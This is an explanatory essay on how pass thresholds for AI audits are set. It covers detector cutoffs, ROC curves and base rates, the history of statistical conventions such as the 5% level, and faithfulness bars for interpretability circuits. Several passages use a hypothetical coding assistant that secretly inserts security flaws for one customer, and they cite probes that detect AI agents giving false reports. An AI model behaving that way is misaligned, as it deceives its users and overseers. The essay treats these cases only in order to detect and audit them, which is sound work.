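# Where numeric pass thresholds for interpretability and safety audits come from

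## What a pass threshold does in an audit

An audit of an AI system examines whether the system meets some requirement, and is often done by people outside the team that built it. Many audits end by comparing a measured score with a pass threshold, or cutoff, which is the score at which the verdict changes from fail to pass. Researchers set cutoffs for explanations of how neural networks work, and AI companies set them for tests of dangerous abilities. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), the journalist Krywko reported that outside auditors increasingly serve as a check on the companies that build the most powerful models, although no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. So the choice of cutoff often falls to whoever runs the audit.

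Suppose an auditor has a detector that gives each model a score from 0 to 1 for hidden behaviour, such as a coding assistant that inserts security flaws only when it works for one particular customer. Models with the fault tend to score high and sound models tend to score low, but the two groups overlap. The auditor must say which score fails. Say she chooses 0.7, so that any model at or above 0.7 fails. (All figures for this detector are invented examples.)

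### Errors, base rates and the curve

The auditor can now make two kinds of error. She can pass a faulty model (a false pass) or fail a sound one (a false alarm). Sensitivity is the share of faulty models that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of sound models that it doesn't flag. Suppose a cutoff of 0.7 gives 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Then one faulty model in ten gets a false pass, and one sound model in twenty sets off a false alarm. A lower cutoff would flag more faulty models but also more sound ones, and a higher cutoff would flag fewer of both. As long as the scores of faulty and sound models overlap, no cutoff eliminates both errors.

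To work out how likely a flagged model is to have the fault, the auditor needs the detector's true and false positive rates and the base rate, which is the share of audited models that have the fault. If 20 models in 1,000 have it, the detector flags 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so only 27% of the flagged models are faulty. If 200 in 1,000 have it, the same detector at the same cutoff flags 180 faulty models and 40 sound ones, so 82% of the flagged models are faulty.

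Each cutoff has its own pair of error rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows them all by plotting the share of faulty cases detected against the share of sound cases flagged at every cutoff. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, describes its use in medicine, where the area under the curve is a popular summary of how good a test is. Guessing would achieve an area of 0.5, and an area of 1 means that some cutoff separates the two groups perfectly.

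The area under the curve is convenient for researchers because they don't have to choose a cutoff. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used it as the main measure of how well lie detectors work on language models. The paper also reported detection rates at a default cutoff of 0.5, but left performance under strict false alarm limits to future work. An auditor has to choose a cutoff, and the area can badly mislead her. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replayed transcripts of AI agents at work through an open model and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on that model's internal activity to detect false reports to the user. The area under the probe's curve was 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. Yet with the cutoff set for a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 runs that contained a false report (18.9%). At a 2% false alarm rate it caught 56.8%,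 and at 5% it caught all of them.

Those false alarm rates are per conversation turn. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, and a single alarm flags the whole run, so the share of honest runs flagged was probably well above 1%, 2% or 5%.

Statisticians have long used a similar cutoff, the significance level, which is the false alarm rate a researcher accepts in advance, by convention often 5%. The p-value is the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) give a similar informal definition in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, published for the American Statistical Association. If we assume the audited model is sound, the p-value of a score of 0.7 is the share of sound models that score 0.7 or higher, which is 5% in the invented example. The chance that a flagged model is sound can be much higher. At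 a base rate of 2%, 73% of the models that fail in the example are sound. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against reading the p-value as this second probability.

### What interpretability research tries to measure

Probes belong to interpretability research, which studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Much of the work looks for circuits, parts of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour, and then asks how good the proposed explanation is. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sort the measurements under five headings:

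- whether the importance that a method assigns to a component matches the effect of actually changing that component;
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers;
- whether the finding survives a new random seed or a reworded input;
- whether the named components cause the behaviour;
- whether the explanation helps people to predict or repair the model.

The most important measure for pass thresholds is faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour an explanation reproduces. One way to compute it is to replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with reference values, measure task performance, and divide by the intact model's performance. If the intact model scores 80 and the isolated circuit scores 76, the result is 95%. Barez and colleagues point out that one recovery score widely used by circuit researchers can rise well above 1 or fall below 0, so such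 figures can't always be read as marks out of a hundred.

### Three kinds of number

People use the word "threshold" for at least three things in AI safety, and a pass means something different for each.

A requirement that a circuit reproduce 95% of a behaviour is a quality bar for an explanation. Passing shows that the explanation is good enough for some use, but not that the model is safe, because a faithful account of a dangerous mechanism would also pass. How high the bar should be depends on the use. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, Ward contrasts a project that must explain accidents after they happen with one that cannot permit any accident and so needs to predict what the model will do. The same percentage probably wouldn't suit both. Barez and colleagues concede that the success thresholds in their framework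 may lack theoretical grounding and will need empirical calibration. A requirement that a detector's false alarm rate stay under 1% is also a quality bar, because it applies to the detector and not the model under audit.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this is the most common kind of threshold in the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers. A model that reaches the level may still be deployed if the safeguards are adequate, so the threshold is more a trigger than a pass mark. A developer who wants to avoid the safeguards wants a low score, whereas someone who proposes a circuit wants a high one. A test that fails to draw out an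 ability the model has will therefore produce a false pass. The detector's threshold of 0.7 resembles a capability threshold in that reaching it has consequences for the model, although the detector measures a tendency and not an ability.

The remaining kind of threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

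The risk from a model depends on its capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that risk thresholds are in principle a better guide to decisions than capability thresholds. But they consider estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to settle decisions. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. On this view, a capability threshold is only as good as the reasoning that ties it to a level of risk, and an auditor can ask to see that reasoning. She should not rely on a threshold's name, since Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for levels that it defined by capability.

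### Why fix a number at all

An audit could require that a model be "adequately understood" and leave the rest to the auditor's judgement. Lawyers call an open-ended requirement like this a standard and contrast it with a rule, whose content is settled in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret, both for the people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily work out what the law requires. A developer who knows that 0.7 fails can run the detector before submitting a model, but would have to guess whether an auditor will find the model "adequately understood".

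A fixed number also makes verdicts comparable and easier to enforce. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that a threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with access to the same resources to reach the same determination. A number alone doesn't quite meet this standard, since two auditors can share a 95% bar and still compute faithfulness differently, so the rule has to specify the measurement as well as the cutoff. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that small choices of metric can produce very different and equally plausible accounts of which components matter.

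Perhaps the strongest reason to use a numeric threshold is that it limits discretion. Once a company has seen a risk estimate, it has a strong incentive to decide that the estimate is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit in advance prevents this, but they concede that a company that cannot move the limit has more reason to produce a low estimate.

A pass threshold reduces a continuous score to a yes or a no, which discards information. With the cutoff at 0.7, a model at 0.69 passes and a model at 0.71 fails, though the detector can hardly tell them apart. A model at 0.99 gets the same verdict as the one at 0.71. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) describes the same problem in medical research, and reports that splitting a measurement at its median loses as much statistical power as throwing away a third of the data. Benish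 finds a similar loss of information in a hypothetical test whose scores follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, with a base rate of 20%. The full score carries 0.106 bits of information about whether a patient has the disease, while the best single cutoff keeps 0.071 bits, about a third less.

Auditors still have reason to use cutoffs, because someone has to approve or refuse the model. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, distinguishes decisions, which require categories, from statistical analysis, which does not. An auditor can therefore apply the cutoff last and record the score next to the verdict. She can also use two cutoffs, like the UK nuclear limits, between which operators must bring the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. For the detector, the equivalent might be to pass models below 0.5, fail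 those above 0.8 and test the rest further.

### Four questions to ask of a cutoff

Someone who inherits a cutoff, or has to defend one, can get a long way with four questions.

1. Who first proposed it, and for what? Altman and Royston observe that researchers often take a round number or copy the cutpoint of an earlier study. The statistician George Cobb, whom Wasserstein and Lazar quote, found a circle behind the 5% significance level: colleges teach it because scientists and journal editors use it, and they use it because their colleges taught it. A number can have a good justification in its original setting and none in the place that borrowed it.

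2. How often does it err on known cases? A score of 0.7 has no meaning until someone has run the detector on models whose condition they already know and counted the false passes and false alarms at each cutoff. The count should use the unit that the verdict is about, whether that is a turn, a run or a whole model.

3. Which costs does it assume? Suppose that lowering the detector's cutoff from 0.7 to 0.5 would catch one more faulty model per 1,000 and flag 50 more sound ones. An auditor who stays at 0.7 is acting as if one false pass does less harm than 50 false alarms. She may be right, but the cutoff commits her to that view whether or not she has thought about it.

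4. Who gains by passing? A researcher may get a publication, a developer a product launch, and an auditor who depends on the developer's goodwill may get another contract. Closeness can matter as much as money. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture". If the party that gains also chose the cutoff, the test cases or the way of computing the score, a narrow pass deserves much less weight.

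## Tracing a cutoff to its source: lessons from statistics

To find out who first proposed a cutoff, an auditor can follow the citations back until she reaches a work that gives the number without citing anyone else for it. She then reads the surrounding passage to learn which metric the author was discussing, how the author meant the score to be used, and what would happen to a case on the wrong side of the cutoff. Statistics offers good examples because its cutoffs are old and several people have already traced them. They mostly found that the original passage supports much less than later authors took from it.

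### The 5% level before Fisher

Researchers usually credit the 5% significance level to Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who popularised it in a 1925 handbook. Others had used almost the same limit before him, but expressed it in units that have since fallen out of use.

The modern unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values scatter around their average. If the values follow a bell curve, about one in three lies more than one standard deviation from the average, and about one in 22 lies more than two. Nineteenth-century authors often preferred the modulus, which is the standard deviation times the square root of two, or the probable error, which is the distance from the average within which half the values fall.

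Francis Edgeworth, an economist and statistician, brought the word "significant" into English-language testing in 1885. Shafer explains in *Significance Testing in the 19th Century* (2019) that Edgeworth meant a large enough difference signified a real one. Edgeworth's test required a difference of two moduli, or 2.83 standard deviations (one modulus is about 1.414 standard deviations). Chance alone produces a deviation that large about once in 214 trials, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, a tenth of the 5% cutoff.

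Edgeworth had a strict test for significance but apparently no fixed level. Wagenmakers, in *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XXI*, therefore oversimplifies a little when he credits Edgeworth with proposing the 0.005 criterion more than a century early. According to a passage that Wagenmakers quotes, Edgeworth also thought smaller differences worth noticing, as weaker evidence. The historian Stephen Stigler, whom Kafadar quotes in *P-Values* (2019), found Edgeworth using levels of 1%, 3.25% and 7%.

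Karl Pearson, who revived this style of testing in Britain around 1900, called a difference "probably significant" at about three probable errors and "definitely significant" at about twice that. A probable error is 0.67449 standard deviations, so three of them are about 2.02 standard deviations. On a bell curve, about 4.3% of values lie farther than that from the centre in either direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.043.

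| Limit | In standard deviations | Chance of a larger deviation in either direction | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three moduli | 4.24 | 1 in 45,000 | The mathematician Joseph Fourier, 1826, for "certainty" |
| Two moduli | 2.83 | 1 in 214 (p = 0.005) | Edgeworth, 1885 |
| Three probable errors | 2.02 | 1 in 23 (p = 0.043) | Karl Pearson, for "probably significant" |
| Two standard deviations | 2.00 | 1 in 22 (p = 0.046) | Fisher, 1925 |
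| The 5% point | 1.96 | 1 in 20 (p = 0.05) | Fisher, 1925 |

Fisher's limit was therefore very slightly looser than Pearson's. The larger change was that Fisher called a deviation significant where Pearson would have called it "probably significant".

### What Fisher wrote

Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, noted that a probability of one in twenty corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, "or nearly 2", and that "it is convenient to take this point as a limit". He then rounded up to two, so his working rule was really 4.6%. He offered no argument that this was the right risk to take. He also knew that he was changing very little, since he remarked a few lines later that three probable errors and two standard errors amount to effectively the same test. (The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, such as an average.)

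In the passage, Fisher is clearer about what the limit was for. A researcher who used it would follow up a false lead only about once in 22 trials, even with only the statistics as a guide. So the harm he had in mind was some wasted follow-up work. He added that small effects would still go unnoticed if there were too little data, and that lowering the standard of significance wouldn't fix this.

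A year later Fisher explained the one-in-twenty level with a farming example, which *On the Verge of Significance* (Torbeck, 2010) quotes at length. An experimenter manures one acre and compares its yield with that of another. If the first acre had never beaten the second by as much as 10% in twenty years of identical treatment, a 10% advantage in the manured year would reach what Fisher called "the verge of significance". Anyone who thought one in twenty too weak could draw the line at one in fifty or one in a hundred.

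Fisher also wrote that researchers should treat a fact as established only when a well-designed experiment reaches the significance level nearly every time. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) interprets this to mean that the level was a filter for discarding weak experiments, and that passing it was not itself a discovery. In 1929 Fisher called the level "arbitrary, but convenient". Kafadar relays a report that Fisher would rather trust ten experiments with p below 0.05 than one with p below 0.005. Probability supports this preference, since if there were no effect, ten such results in a row would occur about once in ten trillion attempts.

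The 5% level had already appeared in Fisher's 1925 handbook, and Pearson's three probable errors were older still, so the dates don't support Torbeck's conclusion that the level was born from "a crop experiment and a manure spreader". Torbeck's point about the stakes is stronger. Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station, where a wrong verdict affected the spreading of manure or the care of pigs and honey bees. Torbeck was writing for pharmaceutical manufacturers, for whom a wrong verdict can have much more serious consequences.

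Printed tables helped turn the 5% level from a convenience into a rule. Before computers, researchers worked out a test statistic by hand and looked up the p-value in a table that listed only a few levels, such as 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001. As *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (2015) describes, they then reported the smallest listed level that their p-value fell below. According to *Statistical significance* (2020), a paper on the 0.05 threshold in medical imaging, Fisher had shortened Pearson's longer tables to save space and probably also for copyright reasons, so some of the authority of 5% may come from publishing constraints.

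Psychologists adopted significance tests quickly. Gerd Gigerenzer, quoted in the blog post *Plausible Reasoning 10*, reports that a search of psychology articles from 1934 to 1940 found only 17 that used them. By 1955, more than 80% of the empirical articles in four leading journals did, and editors had begun to judge research by the level of significance it reached. Ting (2026), in *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)*, attributes this to the rapid growth of research institutions, which had a use for a mechanical rule that people could apply without knowing the context. Torbeck found that by 1998 the *Cambridge Dictionary of Statistics* included the words "Conventionally set at 0.05" in its definition of "significance level".

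### Four rules of thumb

The 5% level might be a special case because it is so famous. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, examined four less famous cutoffs that researchers in organisational psychology learn in graduate school. They read the work that people usually cite for each cutoff. For three of the four, they also searched a citation index for every article in 11 major journals that cited the work between 2000 and 2004, and sorted the articles by what they cited it for.

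**A fit index of 0.90.** A structural equation model is a proposed set of relations among variables, such as workload, job satisfaction and staff turnover. A fit index measures how well the model reproduces the correlations in the data, with values near 1 indicating a close fit. Many researchers treat an index above 0.90 as good, citing a 1980 paper by Peter Bentler and Douglas Bonett. Bentler and Bonett wrote very little on the subject. They said that researchers would need experience to learn what different values meant, and that in their own experience models below 0.9 "can usually be improved substantially", which doesn't imply that models above 0.9 fit well.

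Lance and colleagues found 72 articles that cited Bentler and Bonett's 1980 paper, 40 of them for some other point. Of the remaining 32, 22 credited Bentler and Bonett with the idea that an index above 0.90 indicates a well-fitting model, and 8 used the cutoff without explicitly crediting them. Only 2 reported the remark accurately. Several early citations had been accurate, but by 1987 one group of authors had written that models below 0.90 "should not be accepted", and another that values of 0.90 or higher "reflect a reasonable model". Later authors cited the 1980 paper for a cutoff on the comparative fit index, which Bentler did not introduce until 1990. Bentler shares some of the blame with careless readers, because he wrote in 1992 that excellent models score "above .90 or so".

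In 1998 and 1999 Li-tze Hu and Bentler tested how fit indices behave when the researcher knows whether the model is right, which nobody had done for the original number. They varied the sample size, the estimation method, the shape of the data and the errors built into the model, and recommended a cutoff close to 0.95 for several indices. Their simulations are much better evidence than a remark about experience. But in 2004 Herbert Marsh and two colleagues criticised the reasoning behind the new cutoffs and warned against applying them routinely. A value that separates right from wrong models in one set of simulations may not do so for models with a different structure. Lance and colleagues leave open whether any rule of thumb is appropriate here, and recommend testing competing models against each other.

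The reliability of a psychological test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. Researchers who need a minimum often cite 0.70, from a 1978 textbook by Jum Nunnally. Nunnally gave that figure for the early stages of research, where using a test of modest reliability "saves time and energy". He recommended 0.80 for basic research. For important decisions that depend on an individual's score, he wanted at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

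His reason was the size of the error in one person's score, which is typically the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of (1 − reliability). On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of 0.70, the typical error is 8.2 points, so someone who scores 100 might plausibly have a true score anywhere from 84 to 116. At a reliability of 0.90, the error is still 4.7 points, almost a third of a standard deviation, which Nunnally found alarming. When researchers compare the averages of large groups, much of this error cancels out, so a lower reliability is tolerable.

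Of the 90 articles that cited the textbook, 40 cited it for the 0.70 cutoff. Only 4 of those 40 concerned early-stage research or the development of a new test, while 26 used the cutoff for ordinary basic or applied research. Another 8 cited it and then used tests that fell short of it, and 2 mentioned it only in the abstract. Lance and colleagues conclude that a faithful citation would have given 0.80 in almost every case. Nunnally's 1967 edition of the book had accepted a lower cutoff, 0.50 or 0.60, for early-stage work.

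**An agreement index of 0.70.** Researchers who want to describe a team by averaging its members' answers first check that the members agree. A common index divides the variance of their answers by the variance that random answering would produce, then subtracts the result from 1. On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2, so a team whose answers have a variance of 0.6 scores 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.70. Researchers commonly require a score of at least 0.70, and many support this cutoff by citing articles that Lawrence James published in 1982 and, with two colleagues, in 1984.

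Neither article contains the cutoff, and the 1982 one doesn't mention the index. Lance and colleagues found 79 articles that cited the 1984 paper in connection with the index. Of these, 39 cited it accurately, for the index alone, but 12 explicitly credited it with the 0.70 cutoff. Lance and colleagues traced the cutoff to two other sources. One was a 1990 study by Jennifer George, who cited a personal communication from James dated 4 February 1987. Lance and colleagues describe it as a telephone call. The other was a 1988 book chapter in which James used 0.70 in his examples without recommending it. Lance and colleagues found no citations of the chapter.

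George also pointed out that 0.70 was the figure Nunnally had given for reliability. Many researchers at the time mistook the agreement index for a kind of reliability, partly because James's early papers had called it one. James and others later corrected the interpretation, but the cutoff stayed in use. It suits some versions of the index very badly. The version for questionnaires with several items adjusts the score upwards with a standard formula, *Jr*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*r*), where *J* is the number of items and *r* is the score for a single item. Ten items with a weak agreement of 0.20 each therefore pass with a score of 2/2.8 = 0.71.

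**Eigenvalues above 1.** Researchers use factor analysis to explain many correlated measurements by a few underlying factors, and they have to decide how many factors to keep. Each candidate factor has an eigenvalue, the amount of variation it accounts for, where 1 is the variation of a single original variable. A popular rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Unlike the other three cutoffs, this one began with a proof. In 1954 Louis Guttman showed that the number of such eigenvalues sets a lower limit on the number of factors, and in 1960 Henry Kaiser reached the same value from an argument about reliability.

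But Guttman's proof concerned correlations in a whole population, and researchers nearly always have a sample. The eigenvalues of a set of correlations always average 1. In a sample of pure noise, chance correlations spread them out, so some must exceed 1 even though there are no factors to find. In simulations published in 1986, the rule consistently kept too many factors and never too few, and in a comparison in 2000 it was the least accurate of the methods tested. While this evidence accumulated, the rule became the default in the major statistical packages. Reviews of published factor analyses found that between 15% and 25% relied on it alone.

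Parallel analysis, a better method, had existed since 1965. It generates random data with the same number of variables and cases as the real dataset, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the random data. The cutoff therefore changes with each dataset, which makes it harder to remember but much more accurate.

Lance and colleagues advise against using the eigenvalue rule on its own and call the other three cutoffs quite arbitrary. They stress that they found many accurate citations, so their counts don't show that researchers habitually misquote. The counts come from one field over five years, and other fields may differ.

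### Labels for agreement

The best-known cutoffs for kappa, a measure of agreement between two people who sort cases into categories, have a similar history, but they came with a warning. To correct for chance agreement, kappa is defined as (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *c* is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), Richard Landis and Gary Koch labeled ranges of kappa: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example in the paper, in which neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis.

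The labels can mislead because the same rate of agreement can produce different kappas. Suppose two reviewers label a model's outputs as safe or unsafe and agree on 90% of them. If each calls half the outputs unsafe, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, or "substantial". If each calls only a tenth of them unsafe, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44, or "moderate". A rule requiring "substantial" agreement would reject the reviewers' labels in the second case, perhaps only because unsafe outputs were rare in the sample.

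### How a remark becomes a standard

In each of these cases, someone proposed a number for a limited purpose, and later authors repeated it without mentioning that purpose. They cited Nunnally's 0.70 without saying it was meant for early-stage research, and Guttman's lower limit without saying it applied only to whole populations. People can then apply the number to a different metric, as they did when they took 0.70 from reliability to agreement. They also come to treat it as a minimum. Bentler and Bonett remarked that models below 0.9 could be improved, but later authors used that remark to reject those models, and then to accept the rest.

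This can happen without dishonesty. Lance and colleagues blame much of it on what they call empty references, in which an author supports a cutoff by citing someone who merely used it. Each new use makes the cutoff look better supported without adding any evidence. Once the cutoff appears in tables, software defaults and journal requirements, people can use it without citing anything.

An auditor can check for the same drift in a number she has inherited. Suppose the vendor of the hidden-behaviour detector defends the 0.7 cutoff by citing a published paper (invented, like the detector). The paper used 0.7 to pick out transcripts for a person to read, so a false alarm wasted ten minutes. It also scored single transcripts, while she scores whole models, and it used an earlier version of the detector that gave lower scores. The paper therefore does not justify failing a model at 0.7.

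Restating the cutoff in standard deviations would not help much either. If the scores of sound models average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.15 (again, invented figures), then 0.7 is exactly two standard deviations above the average. Fisher's 4.6% counted deviations in both directions, but only high scores fail a model, so if the scores followed a bell curve, 2.3% of sound models would score above the cutoff. The detector in the example flags 5% of them because its scores don't follow a bell curve.

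Knowing where a cutoff came from isn't enough to judge whether it works. An arbitrary number may happen to work well, and an auditor would find that out by testing it on known cases. Of the four cutoffs that Lance and colleagues traced, the eigenvalue rule had by far the best mathematical justification, yet they tell researchers not to rely on it.

### Redefine, justify or abandon

Statisticians have long known that the 5% cutoff is arbitrary, and they still disagree about what to do. The convention is well entrenched. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* (2023) cites a count of more than 3.4 million p-values in some 385,000 biomedical articles, or about nine per article.

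One proposal is to keep a shared threshold but make it stricter. In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin and more than 70 colleagues proposed lowering the default from 0.05 to 0.005 "for claims of new discoveries", a phrase Wagenmakers quotes with approval. They would call results between the two thresholds "suggestive". Part of their argument is about base rates. Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and detect every true one. At 0.05 they also get 50 false positives, so a third of their discoveries are false. At 0.005 they get 5, and the share falls to about 5%.

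The price is a larger study or more missed effects. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level has only about a 50% chance at 0.5%. To get back to 80%, the researchers need about 70% more data. (The sample size grows with the square of the sum of two bell-curve distances, one for each error rate, and (2.81 + 0.84)² is 1.7 times (1.96 + 0.84)².)

Daniël Lakens and more than 80 colleagues replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018), where alpha means the significance level. They objected to any universal default and wanted researchers to choose a level for each study and report their reasons along with their other design choices. They also worried that larger samples would leave less money for replications. Their view goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who in the 1930s built a theory of testing around the balance between two kinds of error. Neyman and Pearson left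 the error rates to the investigator and never recommended a fixed level, as *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* (2017) points out.

The two camps disagree mainly about how far to trust researchers to choose the threshold. Lakens and colleagues seem to be right that if 5% is wrong because studies differ in their base rates and in the consequences of errors, then 0.5% is wrong for the same reason. But a researcher who may justify any threshold can also find a justification for one that her result already meets. The proposal works only if she commits to a threshold before she sees the data and someone else checks her reasons.

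A third group would drop the cutoff altogether. According to *How feasible is it to abandon statistical significance?* (2020), more than 800 people signed a call in the journal *Nature* to give up the concept of statistical significance. Wasserstein, who co-wrote the American Statistical Association's earlier, more cautious statement on p-values, took a similar position with colleagues in a 2019 editorial. Stang and Rothman (2024), in *Authors' Reply*, note that the editorial was not an official statement of the association. They quote Wasserstein and his colleagues' hope that researchers will stop treating p = 0.051 and p = 0.049 as "categorically different", and will no longer feel obliged to publish selectively "based on a single magic number".

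A categorical difference between p-values of 0.051 and 0.049 is hard to defend. Still, *How feasible is it to abandon statistical significance?* accepts most of the arguments against statistical significance but has reservations about abandoning it completely. Shafer doubts that banning the phrase would achieve anything, because nineteenth-century researchers had the same problems before the phrase existed. He also argues that p-values return whenever people have confidence intervals for a difference. This is a problem for the proposal in *The statistical significance revolution*, where Neugut and Fojo (2024) write that the 5% criterion has "generally functioned well" in cancer research but is too inflexible, and call for more reliance on the 95% confidence interval. (This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.) In the standard case, such an interval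 excludes zero exactly when p is below 0.05, so a reader who only checks whether it includes zero is using the old cutoff.

Kafadar, then president of the American Statistical Association, argued for keeping some kind of threshold. She agreed that a fixed 0.05 isn't sensible, and said that the right level depends on factors such as the size of the study, the number of analyses and the risks of a false claim. But she feared that science without any thresholds would resemble "the Wild West", and she wanted scientists to think in advance about the level at which they would take a result seriously. Even a somewhat arbitrary threshold limits researchers' discretion, as a risk limit set in advance does for a company. But it also gives them a target, and *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* (2024) describes how p-values below 0.05 became "a goal instead of a tool".

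The case for abandoning cutoffs is strongest for scientific papers, which can report an estimate with its uncertainty and leave the question open for the next study. An auditor has to approve or refuse, and the developer usually wants a particular answer, so Kafadar's case for a cutoff fixed in advance is stronger for audits than for science. Different audits can still use different cutoffs. Lakens and colleagues' demand for a justified level fits an audit well, provided that the developer doesn't write the justification and that the auditor records it before anyone runs the test.

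## Cutoffs in use for interpretability metrics

Interpretability researchers seldom justify their cutoffs the way Lakens and colleagues ask. Many report a score without saying what score would be good enough, and those who set a cutoff tend to choose a round number. Deception probes are the main exception, because researchers usually decide how many false alarms they will accept and set the cutoff accordingly.

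### Circuits

A researcher who tests a circuit usually measures the same behaviour three times: in the full model, in the model with everything outside the circuit ablated (switched off or overwritten), and in a model with the circuit ablated too. Then

faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score)

A circuit that does as well as the full model gets 1, and one that does no better than the ablated model gets 0. The simpler calculation given earlier left out the ablated model's score, so a circuit that scored 76 against the full model's 80 got 76/80, or 95%. But if the task has two possible answers, the ablated model might score 50 by guessing. The same circuit then gets (76 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 87%.

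Recent papers differ on whether to subtract the baseline. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) and *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) both subtract it. The latter treats the score as invalid when the full model hardly differs from the baseline, since the formula would then divide by almost zero. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) divides the circuit's accuracy by the full model's without subtracting the baseline, and considers a circuit sufficient if the result is above 0.9. It gives no reason for this cutoff.

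A bar like this is very easy to pass on some tasks. Uddin and colleagues, for example, use a parity task, where the model must determine whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. If the full model were right 55% of the time, a circuit that guessed at random would score 0.50/0.55 = 0.91 and pass. It would score 0 if the chance baseline were subtracted. Guessing barely raises the score on their modular arithmetic task, which has 113 possible answers. They report that circuits for that task preserve 91% of the model's accuracy, plus or minus 2.3%, so the bar lies within the margin of error.

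The score that goes into the formula matters as much as the baseline. In an invented example, a model chooses between two words and gives the right one a probability of 0.98. The circuit alone gives it 0.931, and the ablated model gives it 0.5. Dividing the circuit's probability by the full model's gives a faithfulness of 95%, and subtracting the baseline from both first gives 90%. Chen and colleagues use the logit difference, which for two words is the logarithm of the odds between them. On that scale, the circuit's faithfulness is 67%.

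Chen and colleagues report average scores between 0.15 and 0.55, all below a cutoff of 0.95, for circuits of 50 to 200 features in two small language models. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. Scores varied a lot between prompts, and the highest average, 0.55, had a standard deviation of 0.46. Larger circuits scored higher, but Chen and colleagues focus on circuits of at most 200 features because people struggle to understand bigger ones.

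### The Sparse Transformer bars

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) use a bar of 0.95 in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to fire at a time, which makes individual neurons much easier to interpret. They looked for the circuits behind 16 single-word predictions, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Their faithfulness score is the probability that the circuit alone gives to the word, divided by the probability that the full model gives it. The score leaves out the baseline, which is the probability that a model with no working neurons gives to the word, but this probably matters little here because such a model would rarely predict "eat".

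They also set a bar for completeness, which tests whether the circuit contains everything that the model uses for the behaviour. To measure it, they ablated the circuit, left the rest of the model running, and divided the remaining probability of the word by the original one:

completeness = score with the circuit ablated / full score

Lower scores are better under this definition. Their threshold was 0.2, so removing the circuit must cut the word's probability at least fivefold. They give no reason for either number.

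With up to 50 neurons allowed, 15 of the 16 circuits reached 0.95 for faithfulness and 14 reached 0.2 for completeness. With exactly 20 neurons, 14 met the faithfulness cutoff and 11 met the completeness cutoff. Only 10 met both at that size, according to the figures for individual circuits.

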